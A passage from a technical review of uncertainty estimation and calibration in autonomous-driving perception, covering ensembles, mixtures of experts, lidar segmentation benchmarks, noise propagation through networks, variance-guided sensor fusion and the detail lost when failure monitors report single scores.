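Pavlitska and colleagues derive three uncertainty scores from the experts' outputs. Predictive entropy is the entropy $H(\bar p)$ of the combined probabilities. It is high when the experts disagree, but also when each of them is unsure. Mutual information subtracts the average entropy of the $N$ individual experts, so that only the disagreement remains:

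$$\mathrm{MI}=H(\bar p)-\frac{1}{N}\sum_e H(p_e).$$

Expert variance is the average squared distance between each expert's probability and the mixture's, $\frac{1}{N}\sum_e (p_{e,c}-p_{\text{mix},c})^2$. Three imaginary pixels with two classes, "road" and "not road", show how the scores differ:

| Experts' probabilities of road | Weights | Combined probability | Entropy | Mutual information | Expert variance |
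|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | equal | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | equal | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.47 | 0.15 | 0.26 |

Entropy is the same for the first two pixels, although the experts' predictions match on one and conflict on the other. On the third pixel, the gate gives most of the weight to the expert that favours "road". This makes the combined prediction more confident and lowers its entropy, but expert variance grows because the other expert's prediction is now further from the combined one.

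For the corruption test, Pavlitska and colleagues chose a gate that weights each expert separately for every class, so no expert has a single overall weight. They therefore treated the mixture's output as a third member and averaged all three to compute entropy and mutual information. They note that this may understate the disagreement.

### Nineteen corruptions on A2D2

The corruption suite consists of 15 common image corruptions plus speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and altered saturation, at increasing severity. Besides the ensemble and the mixture, Pavlitska and colleagues tested a single network trained on both kinds of road, using Monte Carlo dropout with two passes. Increasing the number of passes to as many as 20 had not improved calibration.

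The ensemble often had the lowest calibration error on the corrupted images when entropy was the uncertainty score. Its lead was clearest in expected calibration error (ECE) and the Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the true classes.

To measure how well the scores tell right outputs from wrong ones, they divided each image into patches and used a threshold to label every patch as certain or uncertain. A measure called PAvPU gives the share of patches that are either accurate and certain or inaccurate and uncertain. The area under its curve summarises the result over all thresholds:

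| Score | System | Area under PAvPU curve | Highest share of inaccurate patches labelled uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | Dropout | 87.6% | 99.1% |
| Entropy | Ensemble | 79.5% | 97.6% |
| Entropy | Mixture | 79.0% | 100% |
| Mutual information | Dropout | 84.8% | 14.4% |
| Mutual information | Ensemble | 78.0% | 77.4% |
| Mutual information | Mixture | 93.2% | 100% |
| Expert variance | Mixture | 71.9% | 99.6% |

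The mixture has the largest area, 93.2%, when its score is mutual information. When the score is entropy, the mixture no longer beats the ensemble, and dropout beats both. The paper's text describes expert variance as the mixture's best score at every severity, but expert variance has the smallest area in the table.

PAvPU is also an imperfect test of separation. If most patches are accurate, a score that labels every patch as certain will do well without identifying any errors. Dropout with mutual information comes close to doing this. It labeled at most 14.4% of the inaccurate patches as uncertain at any threshold, but its area is larger than either of the ensemble's. The values of 100% mean little, since a threshold low enough to label every patch as uncertain also labels every inaccurate patch as uncertain. The mixture's lead in separating accurate from inaccurate patches is therefore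 less secure than the figure of 93.2% suggests.

One method can be the best calibrated while another best separates right from wrong patches, because a score can separate them even when its values make no sense as probabilities. When the experts disagree, equal weighting pulls the combined probability towards the middle. This lower confidence is appropriate for corrupted images, where accuracy is also lower. A gate that favours one expert keeps confidence higher, which hurts calibration when that expert is wrong.

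Mutual information is such a score. In a second experiment, on clean images from Cityscapes, a dataset of German city streets, the ECE of a two-member ensemble was 1.7% with entropy and 7.1% with mutual information. The maximum calibration error and the Brier score for mutual information were also 7.1%. The three figures would match like this if the score implied near-total certainty everywhere and 7.1% of the pixels were wrong.

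The best-calibrated method also depended on how the images differed from the training data. On 1,421 clean images of roads that were neither clearly urban nor clearly highway, the mixtures were better calibrated than the ensemble on every measure except maximum calibration error. A gate may work better on unusual roads than on noisy images because noise damages the features it uses to set the weights, but the study did not test this explanation. The entropy of the gate's weights was nearly the same for familiar and ambiguous roads, so it would not have helped identify the ambiguous ones.

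The calibration of mixtures also seems to depend on having specialised experts. In the Cityscapes experiment, where all the experts learned from the same kind of scene, the mixtures were slightly worse calibrated than the ensembles. Enlarging the ensemble from two members to ten barely changed its ECE, which stayed at 1.7% to 1.8%.

### Correcting an ensemble's confidence after training

Post-hoc calibration methods, the simplest of which is temperature scaling, adjust a trained model's probabilities without retraining it. In *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation*, Kirscher, Kahl and colleagues (2026) tested whether such corrections still work on degraded images. They trained five networks of the same design on Cityscapes from different random starts and fitted each correction on 50 clean images. They then applied the corrections unchanged to 400 test images degraded by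 noise, blur, excess brightness, JPEG compression or fog, each in a mild and a strong version.

Kirscher and colleagues combined the five networks in two ways, by averaging their probabilities or by averaging the raw scores before the softmax. The choice matters when the networks disagree. If one network gives a class a probability of 0.99 and another gives it 0.40, the average probability is about 0.70, but averaging the raw scores produces 0.89. A single very confident network can thus keep the combined confidence high. The ECE values show the effect:

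| Model | Clean | Mild corruption | Strong corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 6.3% | 7.0% | 15.3% |
| Ensemble, raw scores averaged | 5.8% | 6.2% | 12.4% |
| Ensemble, probabilities averaged | 4.4% | 4.6% | 8.7% |
| Ensemble, probabilities averaged, then temperature scaling | 1.1% | 3.9% | 6.2% |

Kirscher and colleagues conclude that ensembling alone does not reliably correct calibration under corruption. Their results are better for ensembles than this suggests, since averaging probabilities cut the error under strong corruption by 43%. But the ensemble's error was still twice its error on clean images, and larger than a single network's error on clean images.

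Temperature scaling further reduced the ensemble's calibration error, by three quarters on clean images but by less than a third under strong corruption. The temperature is fitted on clean images, so it cannot increase when noise makes the networks more overconfident. Kirscher and colleagues applied the corrections only to ensembles, so it is unclear how much of the ensemble's advantage would remain if a single network got the same correction.

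Matrix scaling is a more flexible correction, but it introduces a new problem. It multiplies the vector of raw scores $z$ by a matrix and adds a constant vector, giving $Wz+b$, so its output can change when every raw score shifts by the same amount. The softmax ignores such shifts, which vary from pixel to pixel in segmentation. When Kirscher and colleagues removed this dependence by using log probabilities as input, ECE fell from 4.5% to 3.5% on clean images and from 11.0% to 8.2% under strong corruption.

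Some corrections also change which class has the highest probability. One correction, which uses a separate matrix for each predicted class, changed the label of 11.1% of the pixels under strong corruption. This lowered the segmentation Dice score from 68.2% to 57.7%, and the ECE, at 7.6%, was still worse than with temperature scaling.

Earlier evidence was more favourable to ensembles. In *Closer Look at the Uncertainty Estimation in Semantic Segmentation under Distributional Shift*, Cygert, Wróblewski and colleagues (2021) trained five networks on Cityscapes and tested them on BDD, a set of American road images that includes rain, snow and night. The individual networks had an average ECE of 4.6%, and their ensemble had 1.1%. For networks trained on images from a computer game and tested on real streets, ensembling reduced ECE from 6.1% to 1.1%, but on images from the game itself it raised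 ECE from 0.2% to 1.0%. Averaging usually lowers confidence, which helps overconfident networks but can make well-calibrated ones underconfident.

The tests differ in several ways that could explain the gap:

- **The members of the ensemble.** Cygert and colleagues combined three network designs and two ways of altering the training images, one of which changed colours and the other imitated the style of paintings. The five networks of Kirscher and colleagues differed only in their random start, so they were more likely to make the same mistakes.
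- **The change in the images.** Moving from German to American streets changes the scenery, the camera and often the weather, while artificial noise and blur destroy detail in otherwise familiar scenes.
- **The training images.** Without the altered colours, one of the 2021 networks had an ECE of 23.4% when it moved from the game to real streets. With them it had 6.5%. Most of the improvement therefore came before any ensembling.
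- **The calculation of ECE.** Kirscher and colleagues computed it for each image and then averaged, which prevents overconfidence in one image from cancelling underconfidence in another. The absolute values of the two studies are therefore not directly comparable.

In both studies, averaging the ensemble members' probabilities improved calibration under changed conditions. The studies differ mainly in how much error remained, and the 2021 result is probably due in large part to its more varied members.

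### Five detectors approach a stop sign

Averages over a test set don't show how an ensemble's confidence changes as the car gets closer to an object. Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tracked these changes for a stop sign in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026). Their ensemble consisted of five existing detectors (YOLOv8, YOLOv9, RT-DETR and two versions of DETR), all trained on the same general image collection. At each distance, they set any "stop sign" probability below 0.20 to zero, then recorded the mean and standard deviation of the five probabilities.

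A run counted as safe if the mean reached 0.75 before the car came within its stopping distance and stayed there. For a speed of $s$ km/h, a reaction time of $r$ seconds and a friction coefficient $f$, the stopping distance in metres is

$$d=\frac{s\,r}{3.6}+\frac{s^2}{250\,f}.$$

At 30 mph (48 km/h), with a one-second reaction time, the stopping distance is about 26 m on dry asphalt and 51 m on wet asphalt. The team used the dry value for all simulated runs, including those in heavy rain, so the test was too lenient in the rain.

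The simulations covered 972 combinations of weather and obstruction, followed by 1,056 more extreme ones. In clear weather with an unobstructed sign, the ensemble's mean rose steadily and passed 0.75 well before the stopping distance, and its spread narrowed as the car approached. Fog and darkness did the most harm among the weather factors.

A parked ambulance that hid part of the sign disrupted this pattern even in clear weather. The mean was almost zero at the stopping distance and did not exceed 0.75 until the car was less than 13.55 m away, about one second of driving. Daytime rain with the same ambulance delayed this point to between 11 and 12 m, as did a combination of darkness, cloud, fog and moderate rain. In these runs the spread was wide from the stopping distance down to about 10 m, so the disagreement showed that something was wrong, but too late for a comfortable stop.

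Confidence did not always rise as the car approached. At night in the rain, again with the ambulance, mean confidence climbed to 0.68 at 16.55 m, fell to 0.55 at 13.55 m and reached 0.75 only at about 12.5 m. It fell more sharply in a test with a real car travelling at about 10 mph, when a person stood partly in front of the sign. The mean had been above 0.75 since about 28 m, then dropped from 0.85 to 0.15 at about 10 m and recovered at 7 m. A planner that reacted to each value separately might brake, release the brakes and brake again. The spread widened sharply during the drop, which could at least have served as a warning.

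There was no such warning in a second real run, at 25 mph. The mean stayed at zero until the car was inside its stopping distance of 19 m, and the spread was very narrow because all five detectors had missed the sign. The cut-off at 0.20 can exaggerate this kind of agreement. For example, probabilities of 0.18, 0.15, 0.12, 0.10 and 0.05 all become zero, and so does their spread. An ensemble that misses a sign in this way gives the same output as it would for an empty road, so no threshold on its mean or spread can distinguish the two.

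Vassilev and colleagues present the spread as a rough substitute for uncertainty and do not test its calibration. Their simulator also simplifies weather and leaves out motion blur. Their two runs in a real car show that both failures can happen outside a simulator, but not how common either one is.

### Lidar scans

Distant objects return fewer lidar points. Feng, Rosenbaum and Dietmayer (2018), in *Towards Safe Autonomous Driving*, examined how this affects the uncertainty of a vehicle detector. Their network predicted a variance for the corners of each 3D box, as a measure of aleatoric uncertainty. For epistemic uncertainty, they ran the network 40 times with dropout and measured the spread of the predicted boxes.

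In the test recordings of a 2018 study by Feng and colleagues, the correlation with distance was 0.54 for the predicted variance and −0.03 for the epistemic uncertainty. The variance was also higher for the hidden corners of a vehicle than for those facing the sensor. Epistemic uncertainty varied with the quality of the detection and was high for trucks, which were rare in the training data, and for "ghost" vehicles that did not exist. The variance thus responded to distance and occlusion, forms of degradation that were common in the training data. The study did not add fog, snow or sensor faults, so it does not show whether the variance also grows with unfamiliar noise. The CRUISE test includes lidar noise but does not measure calibration.

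Corrupted scans are part of a newer benchmark for lidar segmentation, in which a network assigns a class to every point. Kong, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Calib3D*, evaluated 28 networks, most of them on driving data, and exposed one, MinkUNet, to eight disturbances absent from its training data. They also tried several post-hoc corrections, including one of their own that depends on distance. The ECE values for seven of the disturbances were:

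| Input | nuScenes, uncorrected | nuScenes, distance-based correction | SemanticKITTI, uncorrected | SemanticKITTI, distance-based correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 2.5% | 2.2% | 3.0% | 2.6% |
| Fog | 5.5% | 4.7% | 12.7% | 10.9% |
| Snow | 13.8% | 11.3% | 7.1% | 5.6% |
| Wet ground | 2.6% | 2.5% | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| Motion blur | 9.5% | 8.3% | 11.3% | 9.0% |
| Crosstalk | 13.6% | 9.7% | 4.9% | 3.5% |
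| Missing beams | 2.6% | 2.5% | 2.9% | 2.8% |
| Incomplete echoes | 2.4% | 2.2% | 3.2% | 2.2% |

Snow harmed calibration much more than fog on nuScenes but much less on SemanticKITTI, so the results do not support a general ranking of weather conditions. The difference between removing points and adding or shifting them was more consistent. Missing beams and incomplete echoes, which remove points, hardly changed the calibration. Snow, motion blur and crosstalk (interference between signals), which add false points or shift real ones, did far more damage. This is partly because ECE covers only the points in the scan. If a pedestrian's points are missing, the network makes no prediction there that could count as overconfident.

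The distance-based correction addresses a fault that Kong and colleagues found on ordinary scans. Accuracy fell for distant points, but the network's confidence did not fall with it. This differs from the 2018 detector, whose predicted variance did grow with distance, perhaps because that network had a separate output for the size of its error. Kong and colleagues divide the raw scores by $\alpha T$, where

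$$\alpha=k_1 d+k_2,$$

Here $d$ is the point's distance, and $k_1$ and $k_2$ are learned constants. Because $k_1$ is positive, distant points get lower confidence. The temperature $T$ is higher for points whose prediction already has high entropy.

Averaged over the eight disturbances, this correction lowered ECE from 6.8% to 5.6% on nuScenes and from 6.1% to 5.0% on SemanticKITTI. Ordinary temperature scaling lowered it only to 6.6% and 6.0%. Distance is useful because it remains available in bad weather, but it doesn't show how much snow is in the air. After correction, ECE in snow on nuScenes was still five times as large as on clean scans.

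On SemanticSTF, a dataset recorded in real adverse weather, the distance-based correction reduced the ECE of three networks trained on such scans from 5.3–5.9% to 4.1–5.0%. Kong and colleagues did not test ensembles, so the benchmark does not show whether averaging several networks would help more.

A low ECE can also hide poor uncertainty estimates for safety-critical classes such as people and bicycles, because roads, buildings and vegetation supply most of the points. Dreissig, Piewak and Boedecker (2023) therefore scored each class separately on SemanticKITTI in *On the Calibration of Uncertainty Estimation in LiDAR-based Semantic Segmentation*. They removed the most uncertain points step by step and compared the gain in segmentation quality with the gain from the best possible order of removal. A score of zero means the two orders are equally good, and higher scores are worse. With Monte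 Carlo dropout, the score was 0.05 for cars and 0.02 for roads, but 2.90 for people and 2.60 for bicycles.

Giving rare classes more weight in training improved the score to 0.88 for people and 1.58 for bicycles, with no change to the uncertainty method. Before this reweighting, the score for cyclists was a perfect zero, but only because the network never identified one correctly, so no order of removal could improve the result. After reweighting, the network recognised cyclists, and their score rose to 1.88.

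## Two networks built to report the noise in their input

Most of the estimators tested so far were trained only on clean data, then tested on noisy data. Two systems try to handle noise directly. A 2019 system takes the amount of sensor noise as an input. A system from August 2026 trains on artificial sensor faults, along with a record of where each fault damaged the input. Both respond to a limit that the training loss places on ordinary predicted variance.

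### Why a predicted variance misses unfamiliar noise

Let $e$ be the squared error of a prediction and $V$ the variance that the network predicts for it. Apart from a factor of one half, the training loss is

$$L(V)=\frac{e}{V}+\log V,\qquad \frac{dL}{dV}=\frac{V-e}{V^2}.$$

The slope is negative when $V<e$ and positive when $V>e$, so the loss is lowest at $V=e$. With a squared error of 4, for example, the loss is 2.39 at $V=4$, but 4.00 at $V=1$ and 3.02 at $V=16$. The network cannot predict the exact error for each input, so it learns the average squared error across inputs it cannot distinguish.

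The variance output therefore links the appearance of an input to the size of errors in training. From clean images alone, it can learn that errors are large for distant objects or reflective surfaces, but not how fog or a failing sensor affects them. In fog, the predicted variance may rise, fall or stay the same, depending on which training images the foggy one resembles.

Kendall and Gal trained a network to estimate depth in outdoor photographs and then tested it on indoor ones. The average predicted variance hardly changed, going from 0.485 to 0.461, while the epistemic variance from dropout rose from 2.78 to 4.87. Their segmentation results are less clear-cut, since the aleatoric entropy of a network trained on street scenes rose from 0.111 to 0.264 on indoor scenes. A predicted variance can therefore react to unfamiliar input, but its training doesn't guarantee that it will.

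### Passing the sensor's noise through the network

In Loquercio and colleagues' framework, the user supplies the variance of the sensor noise, from a data sheet or from measurements, instead of having the network learn it. The framework then calculates how the noise affects the output. It uses assumed density filtering, an older technique that Gast and Roth (2018) first applied to neural networks in *Lightweight Probabilistic Deep Networks*. This technique replaces each value passing through the network with a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $v$. Each layer transforms both, and the trained weights stay the same.

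For a linear layer $y=\sum_j w_jx_j+c$ with independent inputs, the rule is

$$\mu_y=\sum_j w_j\mu_j+c,\qquad v_y=\sum_j w_j^2v_j.$$

If $y=3a-b$ and $a$ and $b$ each have a noise variance of 0.01, the output variance is $9\times0.01+1\times0.01=0.10$, a standard deviation of 0.32. If the real variance of each input is instead 0.04, the real output variance is 0.40, a standard deviation of 0.63, but the framework still reports 0.32, half the true value. Coverage of the 95% interval drops to 67%, as in the earlier example.

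Nonlinear layers need their own rules. ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, turns a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 into one with mean 0.40 and variance 0.34. An ordinary network would pass on 0, so the assumed noise changes the prediction as well as its variance. The result is no longer normal, since half of its probability is at exactly zero, but the next layer still treats it as normal.

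Propagation covers only the noise in the data. To add epistemic uncertainty, Loquercio and colleagues run the network $T$ times with dropout. Pass $t$ gives a mean $\mu_t$ and a variance $v_t$, and the total variance is

$$\sigma^2_{\text{tot}}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[v_t+(\mu_t-\bar\mu)^2\right],$$

where $\bar\mu$ is the average of the means. If three passes give means of 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4 and a variance of 0.10 each, the total is $0.10+0.027=0.127$. For a network trained without dropout, the framework tries 20 dropout rates afterwards and keeps the one with the lowest negative log-likelihood, so it needs no retraining.

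### When the assumed noise is wrong

The main driving test was to predict the steering angle from a front camera, using about 70,000 images from the Udacity dataset. With 20 passes, the framework handled about ten images a second. On ordinary images, its negative log-likelihood was −1.0, better than dropout alone (−0.72) or noise propagation alone (−0.89). Kendall and Gal's method, which learns a variance, did slightly better at −1.1, but its steering angles were less accurate, with a root-mean-square error of 0.11 against the framework's 0.09.

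In a further test, Loquercio and colleagues added normally distributed noise of known variance to the images but left the framework's assumed variance at 0.01. They scored the methods by log-likelihood, which is the negative log-likelihood with its sign reversed, so higher is better:

| Method | Real variance 0.01 | Real variance 0.05 | Real variance 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout alone | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.03 |
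| Noise propagation alone | 0.74 | 0.37 | 0.04 |
| Kendall and Gal's learned variance | 0.99 | 0.30 | −0.11 |
| Loquercio framework, assuming 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.11 |

Loquercio and colleagues write that their framework's performance drops gracefully and that it copes better than the others with increasing noise. The table supports this only at the highest noise level. At a real variance of 0.05, the framework ties for last. Its score drops by 0.84 from the lowest noise to the highest. Dropout alone loses less, 0.64, but starts from a worse score. The learned variance loses the most, 1.10, as expected of an estimate fitted to cleaner images.

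The test also lacks a control, because Loquercio and colleagues did not report how the framework scores at 0.05 and 0.1 when it has the correct variance. Stronger noise makes steering harder to predict even with a perfect description of the noise, so the table does not show how much of the drop in performance comes from assuming the wrong variance.

### Later work on propagation

*SalsaNext* (Cortinhal, Tzelepis and Aksoy, 2020) applied the framework to a network that segments lidar scans. The network's aleatoric uncertainty was highest at the borders between objects and at long range, and its epistemic uncertainty was highest for rare classes such as motorcyclists. The paper showed aleatoric uncertainty only in sample images and did not test it with a wrong noise value.

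Most later work has concerned the mathematics, particularly the assumption that the values in a layer vary independently. *Exact Gaussian Moment Matching for Residual Networks* (Kuang and Lin, 2026) gives a simple case where the assumption fails. A network copies one input with variance 1 into $m$ units and averages them. The output equals the input, so its variance is 1, but a method that treats the units as independent reports $1/m$. With 100 units, the reported standard deviation is a tenth of the true one. Glare that brightens many neighbouring pixels together could cause this kind of error. The assumption can also overstate the noise. If $a$ and $b$ in the earlier example share the same error, the real variance of $3a-b$ is $(3-1)^2\times0.01=0.04$, not 0.10.

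Kuang and Lin derive formulas that track how the units vary together. These are exact for a network with one hidden layer. For deeper networks, treating the input to each later activation as normally distributed is still an approximation, as *Uncertainty propagation through trained multi-layer perceptrons* (2026) also points out.

Full covariances take too much memory in big networks. Wieczorek, de Andrade and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Sampling-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Bayesian Deep Learning*, estimate that a transformer would need a thousand to a hundred thousand times as much. They keep the independence assumption and correct the accumulated error with scaling factors fitted on held-out data. Their method propagates uncertainty about the weights and treats noisy inputs as a special case. It needs only one pass, with two to three times the usual computation, which removes the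 main computational burden of the 2019 framework. However, because the factors are fitted to particular data, unfamiliar noise could make them inaccurate, as it does with temperature scaling.

A network could also receive the noise level as an extra input and learn how to use it. *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Explicitly Model Input Uncertainty?* (Valdenegro-Toro and Zullich, 2025) tested this on a toy problem and on small images of clothing. Ensembles and Flipout (a method that learns a distribution for each weight) became less confident as the stated noise rose, while Dropout's confidence barely changed. When training on the toy problem covered several noise levels, most methods learned to ignore the stated noise. The description of the set-up suggests that the data stayed clean and only the stated noise changed, in which case ignoring it would not have made the predictions worse. Explicit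 propagation avoids this problem because it calculates the effect of the stated noise instead of learning it.

### Learning where a sensor is damaged

*Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation* (Tao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite approach. Its system, VG-SAF, receives no information about the noise while driving, so it has to detect damage to the camera image and lidar scan from the data alone. It uses its uncertainty estimates to select which parts of each sensor's data reach the planner.

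VG-SAF has one network for the camera, which segments the image and estimates depth, and one for the lidar, which segments a top-down map and detects objects. For every output, the networks also predict a scale $V$ at each pixel or map cell, trained at first with the loss $e/V+\log V$ or a similar one. During training, a program damages the input with one of eight camera faults or five lidar faults, such as mud on the lens, motion blur or a blocked wedge of the lidar's view. The program also produces a mask $M$ that records the damage to each pixel, from 0 for untouched to 1 for destroyed.

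After a warm-up phase, the network processes each training example in a clean and a damaged version, which Tao and colleagues call the clean and noisy branches. Three rules govern the damaged version:

- The ordinary loss counts with weight $1-M$, so the network does not have to learn objects from pixels that no longer show them.
- Where the damage is slight, the prediction should match the one from the clean version.
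- The scale $V$ should rise with the damage, according to the target $\log V_{\text{target}}=\log V_{\text{clean}}+\alpha M$.

Training one output to follow another is called distillation, and here the scale from the clean version sets the target for the scale from the damaged one. With $\alpha=3$, the value for segmentation, a clean scale of 0.1 gives a target of 0.45 for a half-damaged pixel and 2.0 for a destroyed one. For lidar detection $\alpha$ is 4.6, so the target for a destroyed cell is about 100 times the clean scale.

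The network thus gets explicit examples of damage, which clean training data cannot provide. But the ordinary loss gives destroyed pixels no weight, so the designers chose the twentyfold increase there rather than deriving it from measured error. Tao and colleagues call the result calibrated because it follows the severity of the damage, which is different from matching observed error rates. For example, a destroyed patch of sky would get a high scale even if the network still labelled it correctly.

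Batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network using running averages from training, nearly made the method fail. When clean and damaged images shared a batch, these averages fitted neither, and under severe damage the network's uncertainty estimate could fall to its minimum across the whole frame. Tao and colleagues prevent this by freezing the averages after the warm-up.

### How the variance steers attention

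VG-SAF divides each scale by its average on clean data and adds the two scales for each sensor. Because the features sent to the planner are on a coarser grid, it takes the highest value in each grid cell as $\bar V$. A *local gate* then multiplies the features in that cell by $\exp(-\eta\bar V)$, where $\eta$ is a learned positive constant. If $\eta$ were 0.3, features in a cell with $\bar V=1$ would keep 74% of their strength, and those in a cell with $\bar V=10$ would keep only 5%.

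A separate *trust weight* sets how much the system relies on the camera versus the lidar. It depends on the 25th percentile of each sensor's $\bar V$, so a sensor with enough good cells keeps its weight even if its other cells are badly damaged. Training holds the split near 50:50 on clean input, and a limit keeps each sensor's weight between 0.15 and 0.85. The system multiplies the features by both the gate and the trust weight before it predicts four future positions for the car. It also outputs one uncertainty value for the whole planned path.

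The network therefore uses its uncertainty estimate before the damaged features can influence the plan, not only as a diagnostic afterwards. A single pass takes 34 milliseconds.

### Driving with damaged sensors

Tao and colleagues tested VG-SAF in CARLA on 36 routes with an average length of 1.5 km, repeated three times. On each route the sensor fault lasted for the whole drive. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a factor that starts at 1 and shrinks with every infraction. TransFuser, the strongest competitor, combines camera and lidar through attention but has no measure of their reliability. The scores, with standard deviations over the three runs for the two best systems, were:

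| System | Camera damaged | Lidar damaged | Both damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera only | 18.4 | – | – |
| Lidar only | – | 16.8 | – |
| Equal weights | 14.7 | 16.2 | 10.8 |
| TransFuser | 32.1 ± 7.3 | 36.4 ± 6.8 | 24.5 ± 7.0 |
| VG-SAF | 42.6 ± 5.9 | 44.9 ± 5.4 | 38.2 ± 6.1 |

VG-SAF leads by 8.5 to 13.7 points. Three runs are a small sample for judging differences of this size, but VG-SAF leads in all three conditions, and its lead is largest when both sensors are damaged.

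The comparison leaves out some useful baselines. It gives no score for undamaged sensors, so VG-SAF's lead may come partly from driving better in general. Single-sensor systems are scored only when their sensor is damaged, so there is no score for the simplest remedy for a damaged camera, which is to ignore it and drive on lidar, although a car without a camera could not see the colour of traffic lights. Tao and colleagues write that all systems had the same training data but don't specify whether this included the artificial faults. If only VG-SAF trained on them, some of its benefit may come from practice with damaged input rather than from the variance.

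Tao and colleagues tested this more directly with an ablation, switching off parts of the attention mechanism. With both sensors about half damaged, the median error of the planned positions was near 1.3 m without the local gate or trust weight, 0.4 m with the trust weight alone and 0.3 m with both. The reported ratios imply about 0.7 m with the local gate alone, so the trust weight seems to contribute most. But the network had been trained with both parts, so switching them off gave the planner features of an unfamiliar strength. This alone could increase the error, and Tao and colleagues report that the variants were well separated at every severity of damage. Retraining the network without each part would be a more convincing test.

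### Faults unlike those in training

The ablation used random masks and ellipses that did not exactly match any training fault, so the low error with both parts active is some evidence that the mechanism copes with new shapes of damage. Tao and colleagues also made several familiar faults more severe than in training. Severity here is the average of the mask over the image or scan:

| Fault | Severity in training | Severity in test | Increase in $\bar V$ over clean | Change in trust |
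|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera: mud or debris | 5–30% | 59% | 11.8× | −0.02 |
| Camera: motion blur | 23–68% | 91% | 29.1× | −0.07 |
| Camera: colour shift | 1–7% | 11% | 1.1× | 0.00 |
| Camera: signal loss | 100% | 100% | 37.5× | −0.11 |
| Lidar: blocked wedge | 8–25% | 64% | 37.7× | −0.33 |
| Lidar: signal loss | 100% | 100% | 57.9× | −0.47 |

Twelve of the thirteen faults raised $\bar V$ at least 3.2-fold. The exception was colour shift, and Tao and colleagues suggest that the network's features are insensitive to it. The training target is a simpler explanation for much of the weak response, since a mask value of 0.11 corresponds to an increase by a factor of only $\exp(3\times0.11)\approx1.4$. The designers had classed colour shift as mild, and the network's output largely matched that classification. Its effect on driving is unknown because the driving scores are not broken down by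 fault.

The camera's uncertainty also affected the trust weight, or attention, much less than the lidar's did. As damage to the lidar rose from 0 to 90%, its average attention fell from 0.25 to 0.01. The same damage to the camera lowered its attention only from 0.50 to 0.38, still slightly above the intact lidar's 0.34. When both sensors deteriorated together, attention to the camera increased. These weights multiply features of different strengths, so they are not exact shares of influence. But even if each sensor's uncertainty responds correctly to its own damage, the network can give too much attention to the wrong sensor when the two uncertainty scales are not comparable. Tao and colleagues attribute the imbalance partly to the different losses used to train the two networks, and propose further calibration.

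When a signal is lost completely, the local gate cannot find reliable cells, so the paper recommends a separate check of sensor health or a fallback system. All its results come from simulation, where faults may differ from real ones in how they look and how long they last.

### What each system must know about the noise

The 2019 framework needs no noisy training data, but it needs the correct noise variance for every input while the car is driving. It also assumes that the noise is normally distributed, independent between pixels and zero on average. A variance from a data sheet meets these requirements at best for the sensor's own electronic noise. If conditions change, someone or something must measure the new variance and supply it.

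VG-SAF does not need such a figure on the road, and it can locate the damaged part of an image. But its designers must choose the faults in advance, simulate them and decide how severe each one is. The faults can differ in severity and shape from those in training, but the tests did not include an entirely new kind of fault. Designers of trajectory forecasters have a similar choice between training on noisy tracks and supplying the tracker's covariance as an input.

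Fog in front of a camera would be difficult for both systems. It would not change the variance on the data sheet, and it tends to lower contrast over whole regions, which zero-mean noise in separate pixels does not describe. In the 2019 framework, fog could show up mainly in the spread between dropout passes. VG-SAF's eight camera faults do not include fog, so its response would depend on whether the network responds to fog as it does to one of those faults, such as the loss of contrast in its simulated night images.

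## Failure monitors and the effect of simplifying what they report

VG-SAF computes a reliability value for every grid cell and one weight for each sensor. Most failure monitors report far less, often only a warning that the current frame may contain an error. Such a warning is easy to act on but omits details that a planner may need. Input noise can also change how often the warning appears, even if the monitor still ranks errors well.

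### Four levels of detail

| Report | Example | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Full distribution or error map | The probability of every possible position of a cyclist, or the expected error at every pixel | Little |
| Covariance | An ellipse around the cyclist's estimated position | Separate possibilities |
| Single score | The area of that ellipse, or the average uncertainty of an image | Direction and location |
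| Yes/no flag | "Error likely" | How likely the error is |

Rabiee and Biswas (2023), in *Introspective Perception for Mobile Robots*, note that several earlier monitors for robots only classify each input as a success or a failure, while another predicts a covariance. Their method learns the whole distribution of errors. It gets its training examples by checking whether a robot's sensors agree with each other over time, so nobody has to label failures by hand. They also caution that the covariances engineers derive from a mathematical model, though more detailed than a success-or-failure label, are often too small, because the derivation assumes the system has matched every measurement to the right object.

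Even a covariance leaves out information about the shape of a distribution. Suppose a cyclist is equally likely to be 3 m to the left or 3 m to the right of a parked van, with a standard deviation of 0.3 m around each position. The overall distribution has its mean at the van and a standard deviation of about 3 m. A normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation has its highest density at the van, where the cyclist almost certainly isn't.

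### What a single score hides

The area of a covariance ellipse is proportional to the square root of the covariance's determinant. For a covariance without correlation, the determinant is the product of the two variances. The covariances diag(4, 0.04) and diag(0.4, 0.4), in square metres, both have a determinant of 0.16 and therefore the same area. Let the first variance apply along the road and the second across it, and suppose that a neighbouring car appears to leave a gap of 1 m beside the self-driving car:

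| Covariance | Standard deviation along the road | Standard deviation across the road | Area of the 95% ellipse | Probability that the gap does not exist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| diag(4, 0.04) | 2 m | 0.2 m | 7.5 m² | 0.00003% |
| diag(0.4, 0.4) | 0.63 m | 0.63 m | 7.5 m² | 5.7% |
| diag(0.04, 4) | 0.2 m | 2 m | 7.5 m² | 31% |

The sideways risk ranges from negligible to almost one in three, but a planner that receives only the area cannot distinguish the three cases. The entropy of a normal distribution has the same weakness, since it depends only on the determinant. Adding the two variances gives 4.04, 0.8 and 4.04, so the safest case gets the same score as the most dangerous one. A camera can easily produce such cases because it measures direction much better than distance. Its ellipse for a car straight ahead is long along the road, while its ellipse for a car directly to the side is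 long across it.

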